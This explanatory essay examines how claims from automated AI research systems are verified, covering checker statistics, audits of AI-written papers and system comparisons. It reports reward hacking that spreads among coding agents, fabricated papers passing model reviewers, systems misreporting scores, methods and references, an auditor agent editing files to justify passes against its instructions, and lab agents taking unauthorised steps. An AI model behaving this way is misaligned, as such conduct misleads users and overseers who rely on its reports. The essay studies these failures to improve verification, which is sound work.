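A system that can only rerun experiments can credibly report the 9%, but it should present the novelty and the explanation as unverified. Even the 9% has only partly independent support, because a rerun with the same code will repeat any bug in that code.

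### What a stricter checker is worth

Suppose a research system makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true and 800 are false, and a verifier accepts 90% of the true ones, which is 180. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the false claims, which is 240, then 180 of the 420 accepted claims (43%) are true. If it accepts 1% of the false claims, which is 8, then 180 of the 188 accepted claims (96%) are true.

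The generator is the same in both cases, so a capability score for the model would also be the same. The general rule is

odds that an accepted claim is true = odds before the check × (share of true claims that pass ÷ share of false claims that pass)

Before the check, the odds that a claim is right are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The lenient checker multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and the strict checker multiplies them by 0.9/0.01, or 90. For 96% of accepted claims to be right with the lenient checker, the generator would have to get 88% of its claims right before checking, instead of 20%.

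A better generator still helps. If 60% of its claims were true, 82% of the claims the lenient checker accepted would be true, as would more than 99% of those the strict one accepted. The user would also get three times as many true results. A capability score may well predict that kind of improvement, but it doesn't measure the checker.

The calculation also assumes that the system submits each claim once. Many systems revise a rejected claim and try again. If each revision of a false claim has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 revisions passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With a checker that makes random errors, more attempts therefore make a false claim more likely to pass. A proof assistant doesn't have this problem, because an invalid proof won't pass by luck however many times the system tries. This makes a long unattended search much safer with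 a proof assistant than with a model reviewer.

### Verifier-matched autonomy

In the ICML version of their survey, Beneventano and colleagues call the underlying principle *verifier-matched autonomy*. In their view, knowing how much a system does without people is meaningful only if we also know the strength, cost and delay of the verifier that checks its claims.

The longer version distinguishes four settings by what can decide a paper's main claims, regardless of academic discipline. A biology paper that reanalyses existing data belongs in the code and data setting, while a paper on whether a new drug works needs a trial.

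Formal proof allows the most autonomy. APOLLO, a theorem-proving system, uses the errors a proof assistant returns to break a failed proof into smaller lemmas and repair them. People still have to choose the conjectures and decide whether a result is interesting. The typical failure comes from general-purpose writing systems that never use the proof assistant. They produce text that reads like a proof but omits or misstates a step, and a quick reading is unlikely to reveal the error.

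With code and data, a system can still do much of the checking itself by rerunning its analysis. The typical failure is a program that runs and produces convincing figures from a shallow experiment. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes one way this happens. If the verifier is a single average, it can give a higher score to a change that damages the model in places the average hides.

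Suppose 90% of the researcher's test images show common objects and 10% show rare ones. Slower training cuts the error rate on common objects from 10% to 5% but raises it on rare objects from 30% to 45%. The average error rate still falls from 12% to 9%, and a rerun gives the same result. A doctor who needs the network to recognise rare cases would be worse off.

Instruments and simulators bring a system closer to the physical world, but their output is usually a proxy for the claim that matters. Beneventano and colleagues call the typical failure "proxy collapse", which means treating success in the simulator or apparatus as scientific success. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds without human intervention during the runs. According to Ding and colleagues, later scrutiny of how it identified those compounds showed how much its success depended on reliable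 measurement.

AILA, a system for operating an atomic force microscope, is relevant to capability scores because good results on questions about materials science did not carry over to reliable work with the microscope. When the wording of their prompts changed, its agents departed from their instructions and took unauthorised steps.

In much of biology and medicine, the decisive test happens outside the system. It may need cell cultures, animals or patients, and it is often slow, expensive and subject to ethical approval. When systems fail here, they typically assemble published papers and partial data into a coherent story that overstates what anyone has validated. Google's AI co-scientist avoids this by presenting its output as hypotheses for laboratories to test. Another system, POPPER, tests measurable consequences of a hypothesis and controls the rate of statistical errors, but passing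 those tests doesn't establish that a treatment works.

Some hypotheses also can't be decided from the available data. BioDSA-1K, a benchmark of biomedical hypotheses, includes such cases, and the correct answer for them is that the evidence is insufficient. A system that can only answer "true" or "false" will overclaim on these cases, however good its analysis is.

Beneventano and colleagues derive the principle from a survey of systems and don't measure how reliability changes as autonomy increases. They also leave open whether better engineering could achieve full autonomy in biology or whether it is impossible in principle. Faster robotic laboratories would shorten many experiments, but a claim about five-year survival would still take five years to test.

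### A ladder of checks

Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers by whether passing the check means that the claim is true, and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Where it is common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Proof assistant | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that execute the output | Coding agents |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories |
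| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Learned or indirect measure of quality | Systems that optimise a stand-in for the real goal |
| VI | Human expert | Joint work by people and AI |
| VII | Agreement between agents, or system logs | Teams of agents |
| VIII | A model's own judgement | Model reviewers |

Most of the research agents in the survey rely heavily on tiers IV to VIII. Nine systems in the sample ran a closed loop, in which results fed into the next round of research without a person in between. Seven of these used a mechanical check, such as running a test program, and the developers of an eighth claimed success without an independent check. Physical experiments validated the loop only for CAMEO, a materials system that predates language-model agents.

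Confidence scores from scientific models rank lower as verification than many users might expect. A model that predicts protein structures can give a confidence score for each part of a structure, which helps an agent decide what to examine. But the score is the model's estimate of its own reliability, and it can be high for a wrong structure if the protein is unlike anything in the training data. A test that executes the output doesn't depend on that estimate.

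Ding and colleagues' ladder ranks human experts below learned measures of quality because an agent can mislead an expert. This is its most debatable placement, since a check that is hard to fool may still not cover the whole claim. Unlike a proof assistant, an expert can notice that a theorem isn't the one people wanted. The ladder is therefore more useful for choosing between two checks on the same claim than for comparing checks on different claims.

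Ding and colleagues conclude that trust in a system should be a profile over its claims, with each claim rated separately. A chip-design agent can reach tier II for circuit code that passes hidden tests, but only tier VIII for layout features that another model assesses visually. A single grade of tier II for the whole agent would hide the weaker check on the layout.

### Why critique is not verification

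Critique is commentary on a text by a person or model that has not examined the data, code or experiment behind it. It can reveal a vague claim, a missing comparison or a contradiction between two sections. Researchers often value it. Beneventano and colleagues cite a survey in which 82.4% of researchers rated GPT-4's feedback as more beneficial than at least some human reviews. At ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, a model gave feedback on 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers revised their reviews. Neither figure shows that anyone caught more scientific errors.

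No reviewer, however capable, can tell a real experiment from a perfect fabrication by reading only the text. Fabrications are rarely perfect, though, so how many a reviewer catches in practice has to be measured.

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running any experiments. Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper, and the panel accepted it if its average score reached a threshold. Of the two thresholds used, the stricter was set to match ICLR 2025's acceptance rate of about 32%. A real paper that reached the looser one had an estimated 50% chance or better of being accepted by people.

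The fabricated papers fell into six groups, each using different methods of persuasion. The panel's acceptance rate ranged from 32% to 67% across the groups at the stricter threshold, and from 49% to 82% at the looser one. Conference acceptance also depends on originality and importance, so these rates don't measure only whether reviewers can recognise true results. Still, the panel accepted fabricated papers at least as often as it was calibrated to accept real ones, so acceptance was no evidence that the experiments had taken place.

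Across the groups, at least one reviewer raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of papers, but the concern often had little effect on the score. When o3 raised one, it still gave an accepting score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the group. Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication increased the share of papers with a warning from 57% to 86%, yet acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The hard blockers in pAI/MSc's internal review avoid this particular problem by capping the score.

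Jiang and colleagues also tested detection directly on 100 papers, half of them fabricated. The best model, o3, flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones. If unflagged papers pass, 55% of real papers and 18% of fabricated ones would pass, a ratio of about 3, the same as for the lenient checker in the illustration. The other two models were right between 45% and 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

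These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably notice more inconsistencies. Access to evidence probably matters too, since a model in the earlier experiment on flaws in AI-written papers did much better once it had the logs and code. A model reviewer that opens those files and compares them with the paper is doing some verification.

Human reviewers also miss errors they don't check for. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, contained fabricated citations. Anyone could have found the citations to papers that don't exist by looking up each reference, without expert judgement. Peer review also already includes critiques written by models. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software,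 that 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI.

### Closure failure

A paper can pass several valid checks and still claim too much. Suppose every citation in the researcher's paper is real, a rerun reproduces the 9%, and a reviewer finds the argument clear. The abstract states that slower training improves neural networks, but the experiment covered only one small network. None of the checks tested whether the evidence supports a claim that broad.

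Beneventano and colleagues use the term *closure failure* for when a document presents a question as settled before anything has verified the answer. It differs from an ordinary hallucination, such as an invented citation, because each detail in the document may be correct. They warn that better models could invent fewer details and still make closure failure worse, if their writing improves faster than the means of verification. The DISCERN results make this prediction plausible, since agents there sometimes recognised a problem without fully adjusting their conclusions.

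One proposed remedy is for systems to record each claim's status and which other claims depend on it. The record would separate what the work has established from what only fits the evidence and what still needs an outside test. If a late experiment showed that slower training fails on larger networks, the system could then find every sentence that relies on the general claim about slower training, including the one in the abstract. A longer context window lets a model read the whole paper at once, but it doesn't record which claims depend on which.

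### Are the checkers in a team independent?

Adding another model reviewer is cheap, but agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose a claim has to pass two of the lenient checkers from the illustration. If their errors are independent, 81% of true claims and 9% of false ones pass both, so 69% of accepted claims are true, up from 43% with one checker. If the two checkers always give the same verdict, the figure stays at 43%.

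Real checkers probably fall in between. Suppose a fifth of false claims fall in a blind spot that both checkers share, so those claims always pass. Each checker still passes 30% of false claims overall, but only 49% of accepted claims are true. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would never catch that fifth.

In *BadScientist*, Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging more reviewers makes a panel's score less random, provided that the reviewers judge independently. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the reviewers tend to make, which explains why their panel still accepted many fabricated papers.

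Ding and colleagues list several reasons to expect models to share errors. Models learn from similar data, tend to give higher scores to text that resembles their own, and sometimes abandon a correct answer when another agent confidently disagrees. Debate between agents can therefore increase agreement without increasing accuracy.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how quickly agents that share their work can stop being independent. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. He instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete properly.

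In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but behavior varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

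The checker arithmetic left out any further damage from a false acceptance. In Vaid's teams, accepting one cheat also made later work worse. If 16 agents see the same accepted cheat and then submit passing code, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to 16.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly all saw it marked "rejected", but 59 still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the spread. An honest agent's warning was also less effective if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record hadn't labelled the cheat.

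This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because Vaid studied how the cheat affected the agents doing the work. The reviewer's near-perfect record shows that a model can sometimes catch cheating by copies of itself, although a reviewer that rejected everything would also catch every cheat. The experiments do support some caution about letting reviewers read a team's shared history. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents with no such history.

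A human reviewer is more independent but may not see enough. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the reviewers couldn't tell which part of the code had caused a fault. It made progress again once the feedback included information about the code. A reviewer's approval therefore means little unless the record shows what they examined.

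### Two discoveries, several verifiers

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. Yang and Mills introduced this type of theory in 1954, and physicists use it to describe the strong nuclear force. Showing that the quantum version is mathematically well defined was a longstanding problem in mathematical physics (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026).

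OpenAI's proof was written for Lean, a proof assistant, so a computer could settle whether it was valid, but not whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced. A committee of five experts took on that second question. In its November 3 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reported that it was still comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones.

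By November 25, Douglas and colleagues had found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The result is correct, but they also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. The proof's validity, meaning and attribution thus needed different checks.

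The expert checks took weeks, and the committee withheld the proof in the meantime, which caused controversy. It then released the rest of OpenAI's material, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew about. Those labels guard against closure failure because they show readers which results have not yet been checked.

The same care applies to OpenAI's wider release of 722 mathematics papers in October. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. The post argues that AI-generated Lean code is valuable evidence only after further tests, which nobody had yet done systematically for this release. Lean has also had a soundness bug. Such a flaw can let a proof assistant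 accept an invalid proof, so even tier I isn't perfect.

Anthropic's announcement of a new enzyme system in September 2026 also combined several claims. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Such a search can support the claim of resemblance, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work. CNN (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that their function was still unknown in early October.

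The finding's novelty was also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. An experiment could establish what the enzymes do, but not who found them first or how much people guided the search. Settling those questions would take the Copenhagen team's dated records and a full log of the agents' instructions.

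## What do audits find in the papers these systems produce?

Computer experiments leave code and logs, so other people can compare a finished paper with what the system did. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScientistOne* for 75 papers, 15 from each of five research systems. They also built ScientistOne, the system that did best in the audit.

Each system worked three times on each of five problems from computer-systems research, such as routing data through cloud networks at the lowest cost. A benchmark program scored the solutions, and the systems wrote papers about them. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit had four checks:

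1. The auditors reran the submitted code and compared its score with the one in the paper. They allowed a difference of 1%, or more where scores naturally vary between runs.
2. Language models read the code for violations of the task's rules, such as hardcoded answers, and voted on each paper.
3. A program looked up every reference in scholarly databases.
4. Language models voted on whether the method section described the algorithm in the code.

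The first check covers only 12 papers per system, because scores on one problem depend on the speed of the hardware. The last column of the table shows the average rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, that an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer gave the papers. These ratings aren't part of the audit.

| System | Score matched | Broke task rules | Nonexistent references | Method matched code | AI reviewer's rating |
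| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 2.5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 1.9 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 2.5 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 3.4 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 4.5 |

Several of the failures come from how a scaffold passes information between stages. In The AI Scientist v2, the writing model receives summaries of all the experiments. In four of the seven papers that failed the score check, it took the score from a different experiment than the submitted code. One of these papers reports 25.39, but its code scores 22.79. In AutoResearchClaw, the writing stages have no access to the logic of the submitted program, so the writing model makes up a plausible method. One of its papers describes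 an algorithm with three special features, none of which is in the code, although the reported score is within about 3% of the rerun.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* found that The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both choose which experiments to report using an internal score that takes test results into account. A run that scored well on the test by chance is therefore more likely to reach the paper. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes reduced the dataset or generated their own without reporting it.

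Other failures in the ScientistOne audit have more innocent causes. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs relied on helper files that were missing from the rerun. The AI Scientist v2 is designed to train neural networks, so Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of its instructions to make it work on these problems. They advise leaving it out of comparisons on task rules and methods.

ScientistOne's results show that a system can avoid most of these faults, but its makers designed it around the same standard that the audit applies. Before releasing a paper, the system checks each claim against the log, code or source behind it. Even so, one of its papers describes a fixed routing procedure as "LLM-guided evolutionary search". It also doesn't deserve its clean record on task rules, because one of its programs rearranges values between the columns of a table to inflate the score. AI-Researcher's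 one violation was for the same trick, but only one of five AI judges noticed it in ScientistOne's code, so the audit didn't count it.

Meng and colleagues disclose this case themselves. People confirmed every failure on the first three checks, but nobody searched systematically for failures the checks had missed, so the true failure rates are probably higher. The reference check also tests only whether a source exists, not whether it supports the text.

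Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. A better model may invent fewer references, but it will still have to guess at the method if the scaffold doesn't give it the code.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve experiments failed and four of seven manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. It also cites SciIntegrity-Bench, where 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed work. Its designers chose situations that test a system's integrity, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary research.

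### How much can an outsider check?

Meng and colleagues ran the systems themselves, so they had the code for every paper. Outsiders often have less to examine. Ding and colleagues read the full papers on 24 runnable research systems and recorded what each team had disclosed.

| Disclosed or released | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| Code | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| How the system or team selected its results | 16 of 24 (67%) |
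| Random seeds or records of the runs | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 of 24 (38%) |

A random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in an experiment, such as the order of a network's training images. Suppose someone reruns the experiment that tested slower training and gets an error rate of 9.6% instead of the paper's 9%. Without the seed or the original log, they can't tell whether the difference is due to chance or the paper is wrong.

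The survey found that only one of nine closed-loop systems, CAMEO, had an externally validated check. That finding depends on a strict rule that an outside measurement or checker must help decide each next step. ChatBattery, for example, tested its final candidate in a laboratory, but the result didn't guide the search, so Ding and colleagues don't count it as a closed loop of this kind.

Some of these figures are tentative because they rest on one person's labels. A second person independently labelled ten of the systems. The two agreed 90% of the time on which artifacts a team had released, but only 60% on novelty checks and on the selection of results, and 50% on the level of autonomy. The second person read only abstracts, which rarely mention seeds or logs, so the comparison measures how consistently people can apply the labels, not whether the first person read the papers correctly.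 The figures for code and seeds are more reliable than those for novelty checks and closed loops.

Ding and colleagues didn't record how well the systems perform, so their survey can't show whether higher-scoring systems disclose more. They also didn't test whether the released code runs.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to run and audit the code in the 188 repositories released by AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published AI models. They could not audit 92 of the repositories, usually because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Of the other 96, 33 reproduced their reported numbers and 28 had at least one problem in the code, most often an algorithm that differed substantially from the one in the report. Only 25 reproduced their numbers and had no such problem.

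These counts also show that a reproduced score is weak evidence that the method is sound. Of the 33 repositories that reproduced their numbers, 8 (24%) had a problem in the code, compared with 20 (32%) of the 63 that didn't reproduce them. In a sample of this size, that difference could easily be chance.

Failure to reproduce a number isn't evidence that it was fabricated. In one case, the file that should have held a trained model contained a web page. The audit found one repository with hardcoded results and none with a fabricated dataset.

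### Do scores predict what an audit finds?

The five systems in the ScientistOne audit used the same model, but the share of papers whose method matched the code ranged from 20% to 93% across systems. The model's capability score therefore can't explain the difference.

The benchmark scores of their solutions were somewhat more informative. AutoResearchClaw had the lowest score on four of the five problems and also had the fewest accurate method sections. But on one problem, the best solutions of all five systems scored either 26.25 or 26.26. On another, scheduling database transactions, ScientistOne came fourth despite its clean audit.

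ScholarPeer, the AI reviewer, ranked the systems in the same order as the check on methods, including a tie. This agreement supports reviewer scores, but ScholarPeer also gave The AI Scientist v2 and DeepScientist the same average, although one invented none of its references and the other invented 21%. Five averages are too few to establish a pattern, and they don't show whether a system's better-rated papers were also its sounder ones.

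In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three coding agents by having them write 117 papers in a minimal scaffold called ResearchArena. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. Each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, scored every paper from the manuscript alone. The three agents then reviewed the papers with access to the code and logs, and two of the human authors inspected each paper and its files.

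| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, manuscript alone (0 to 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradicted their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

The manuscript score correctly ranked Kimi Code last. It also put Claude Code well ahead of Codex, although Claude Code's papers contradicted their own files about six times as often. Once reviewers could see the files, Claude Code's lead shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Codex reported its work more honestly but was less ambitious. It often presented its work as a pilot study, and its experiments were too small more often than Claude Code's. Which agent is better therefore depends on whether a user prefers a narrow result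 or a broader one that needs more checking.

After inspecting the 117 papers, Zhang and colleagues judged that none was good enough for a leading conference. The average scores from the manuscript alone had made the agents look close to human researchers. Claude Code averaged 5.45, about the same as the weighted average of 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR 2025.

The Stanford reviewer was also poor at judging human-written papers. The auditors judged from its reviews that it would have accepted 76% of a sample of papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those it rejected. Its average scores for the two groups differed by 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers. This comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted.

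Newer models have replaced all three models in the study, so its fabrication rates shouldn't be applied to current agents. The rates also aren't comparable with the reference figures for ScientistOne, because Zhang and colleagues count papers with at least one bad reference, including real works cited with wrong details, while Meng and colleagues count individual references.

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that scores predict audit results. FARS, a research system from the company Analemma, wrote 166 papers in 417 hours at about $1,120 each. Fifty-five volunteers, mostly doctoral students, wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. The reviewers had the code, logs and raw data, and had to look for eight kinds of integrity problem, such as invented citations and methods that don't match the code.

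| Overall rating | Reviews | Reviews that reported an integrity problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23 | 10 (43.5%) |
| 2 | 121 | 27 (22.3%) |
| 4 | 88 | 9 (10.2%) |
| 6 | 50 | 1 (2.0%) |

No reviewer gave a rating above 6, the threshold for acceptance. Reviewers reported problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%).

The trend is steep, but the same reviewer gave the rating and reported the problem, with the files at hand. A reviewer who finds invented results is likely to give the paper a low rating. Reviewers may also have looked harder for faults in papers they already disliked. The table therefore doesn't show that a score given without the files would have predicted the problems. Analemma ran the study itself, and two of the reviewers work there.

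A better test would have one group score the manuscripts alone and another audit the files. Zhang and colleagues have released both kinds of results for their 117 papers, so someone could compare each paper's score with its audit.

None of these studies tested whether a general capability score such as the Epoch index predicts audit results. ResearchArena comes closest because it compared models, but it used only three and ran each in its developer's own coding agent. A proper test would need many models in the same scaffold.

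### Accurate records of weak research

A paper can also match its files and still not be worth publishing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two such cases with a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the research question behind a paper that isn't yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, then review what the agent produces.

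They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model changes in character. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments.

The original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical problem without help. Their early ideas also resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests and built their papers around the failures. In the second project, the agent tried a handful of signals without success and concluded that no useful signal of that type existed. The human author called this a "proof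 by example" fallacy.

Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft. It also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. An audit like the one for ScientistOne might have passed both papers, since that kind of audit doesn't cover whether an experiment was large enough or worth running.

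Success on more checkable tasks was a poor predictor of success here. Kirgis and colleagues contrast these failures with agents' progress at reproducing published research, where the question and method are already settled.

The AI reviewers disagreed. The agents' own reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF, never accepted a draft and raised many of the experts' objections. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Because both papers were poor, the results can't show whether the stricter reviewer can recognise a good paper or rejects everything.

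Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures.

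Stronger models have since replaced both. Even at the time, the team couldn't test Anthropic's best model, because Anthropic had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. The rejections are therefore weak evidence about what agents can do now.

### Human work and the auditors' own mistakes

High failure rates are hard to interpret without a comparison, since people also publish code that doesn't run. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) audited 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. People carried out ten of the projects. In another ten, an agent tried to replicate a published finding, and in the remaining ten, an agent worked on an open question.

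MechEvalAgent, a system built on Claude Code, audited the projects. It answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions as it reads the report, runs the code and tests whether the findings hold for new models or data. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one question on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence, which covers whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

These figures sound worse than they are because the auditor checked each project three times, and a "no" on any pass counted as a failure, even for a minor fault such as repeated code. On average, projects failed 27% of the individual questions on consistency.

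Some faults were serious. In one project, the agent wrote that its results strongly supported its explanation of a network's behaviour, although the part of the network it had identified retained −4.2% of the original performance. One of the ten human projects lacked the code for two analyses in its paper, but ten projects are too few to compare people and agents reliably. The agent-written projects all came from one research agent, so the study can't show whether higher-scoring agents fail less often.

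Three of the human authors answered the same questions, with one person per project, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans had missed. Some of the 51 are matters of interpretation, but the humans generally agreed with its assessments, rating them above 4.7 out of 5. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an agent-written project, while people averaged 2.2 hours per project.

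Its agreement with the human experts was above 80%, but fell to about 45% on average when it couldn't run the code or could read only the report. In both cases it failed too many projects, whereas the Stanford reviewer, which also lacked the full evidence, tended to be too lenient.

Automated auditors also need supervision. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files. ReAgent, Shen and colleagues' automated auditor, matched their manual verdicts on both the code and the numbers for only 71% of repositories. Codex, a general coding agent given the same task and model, matched them for 35%.

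Papers about auditing can contain unsupported claims too. Meng and colleagues write that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five problems, but their results table shows that three of the five systems did worse than the experts on cloud routing.

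## How can systems be compared, and decisions made, without relying on one score?

A laboratory choosing a research system can rarely audit it first, but it can fill in a short record from what the developers have published. Five fields are enough: the artifacts the system must give its user, its grounding substrate, the verifier of its main claims, the steps left to people, and the known failures. The first field corresponds to the artifact contract that Abdelmoneum and colleagues set out for pAI/MSc.

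Two systems described in *Nature* make a useful comparison. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which generates machine learning ideas, tests them and writes papers about the results. One version starts from code that people supply, while the other, which the audits call The AI Scientist v2, writes its own. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) presents a Google system that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test, so far mostly in biomedicine.

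| | pAI/MSc | The AI Scientist | Co-Scientist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artifacts owed | Paper, literature review, research plan, assessment of results | Code, experiment notes, figures, paper, review of the paper | Ranked hypotheses with reasons, citations and proposed experiments |
| Grounding substrate | Published papers, executable code, written proofs | Published papers, executable code | Open-access papers, web search, specialised AI models |
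| Verifier of the main claims | Agents that check proofs and experiments, then the user | Running the code, then a model reviewer | Laboratory experiments outside the system |
| Human steps | Supply the hypothesis, steer the run (at most ten times, as a design goal), check the paper | Choose the topic; in the published test, also pick the best outputs at each stage | Set the goal, choose among the hypotheses, run the experiments |
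| Known failures | Earlier versions kept editing finished work and drifted off topic | Weak ideas, code that doesn't match the idea, inaccurate citations | Invented facts, errors inherited from unreliable papers, missing negative results |

Only pAI/MSc has a formal artifact contract. For the other two systems, the first row lists what they normally produce.

### How strict are the verifiers?

Naming a verifier doesn't show how strict it is. The AI Scientist's model reviewer writes five reviews of a paper and then decides whether to accept it. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's actual decisions using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would reject. On papers from 2025, which the model can't have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%. Human reviewers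 reached the same figure in an experiment at NeurIPS 2021.

The two kinds of reviewer reach that average in opposite ways:

| Reviewer | Accepts, out of accepted papers | Accepts, out of rejected papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 83% | 52% |
| Human | 48% | 17% |

Under the odds rule for verifiers, the model's approval multiplies the odds that a paper belongs to the accepted group by 0.83/0.52, or about 1.6, while a human reviewer's approval multiplies them by 0.48/0.17, or about 2.8. The comparison is rough because the papers come from different conferences, and acceptance isn't the same as truth. Still, the two 66% figures alone would give a reader no reason to trust one approval more than the other.

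Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses in a tournament. A model compares them, in some cases after a simulated debate, and the results update their Elo ratings, a method that comes from chess. In the standard formula, a hypothesis that is ahead by d points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system spent more computing time. But a rating only measures how often a hypothesis wins in the model's judgement.

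Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank the output of Co-Scientist and three general models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, a narrow lead given that the four ranks average 2.5. The sample was small, and the researchers say that reliable conclusions need further studies.

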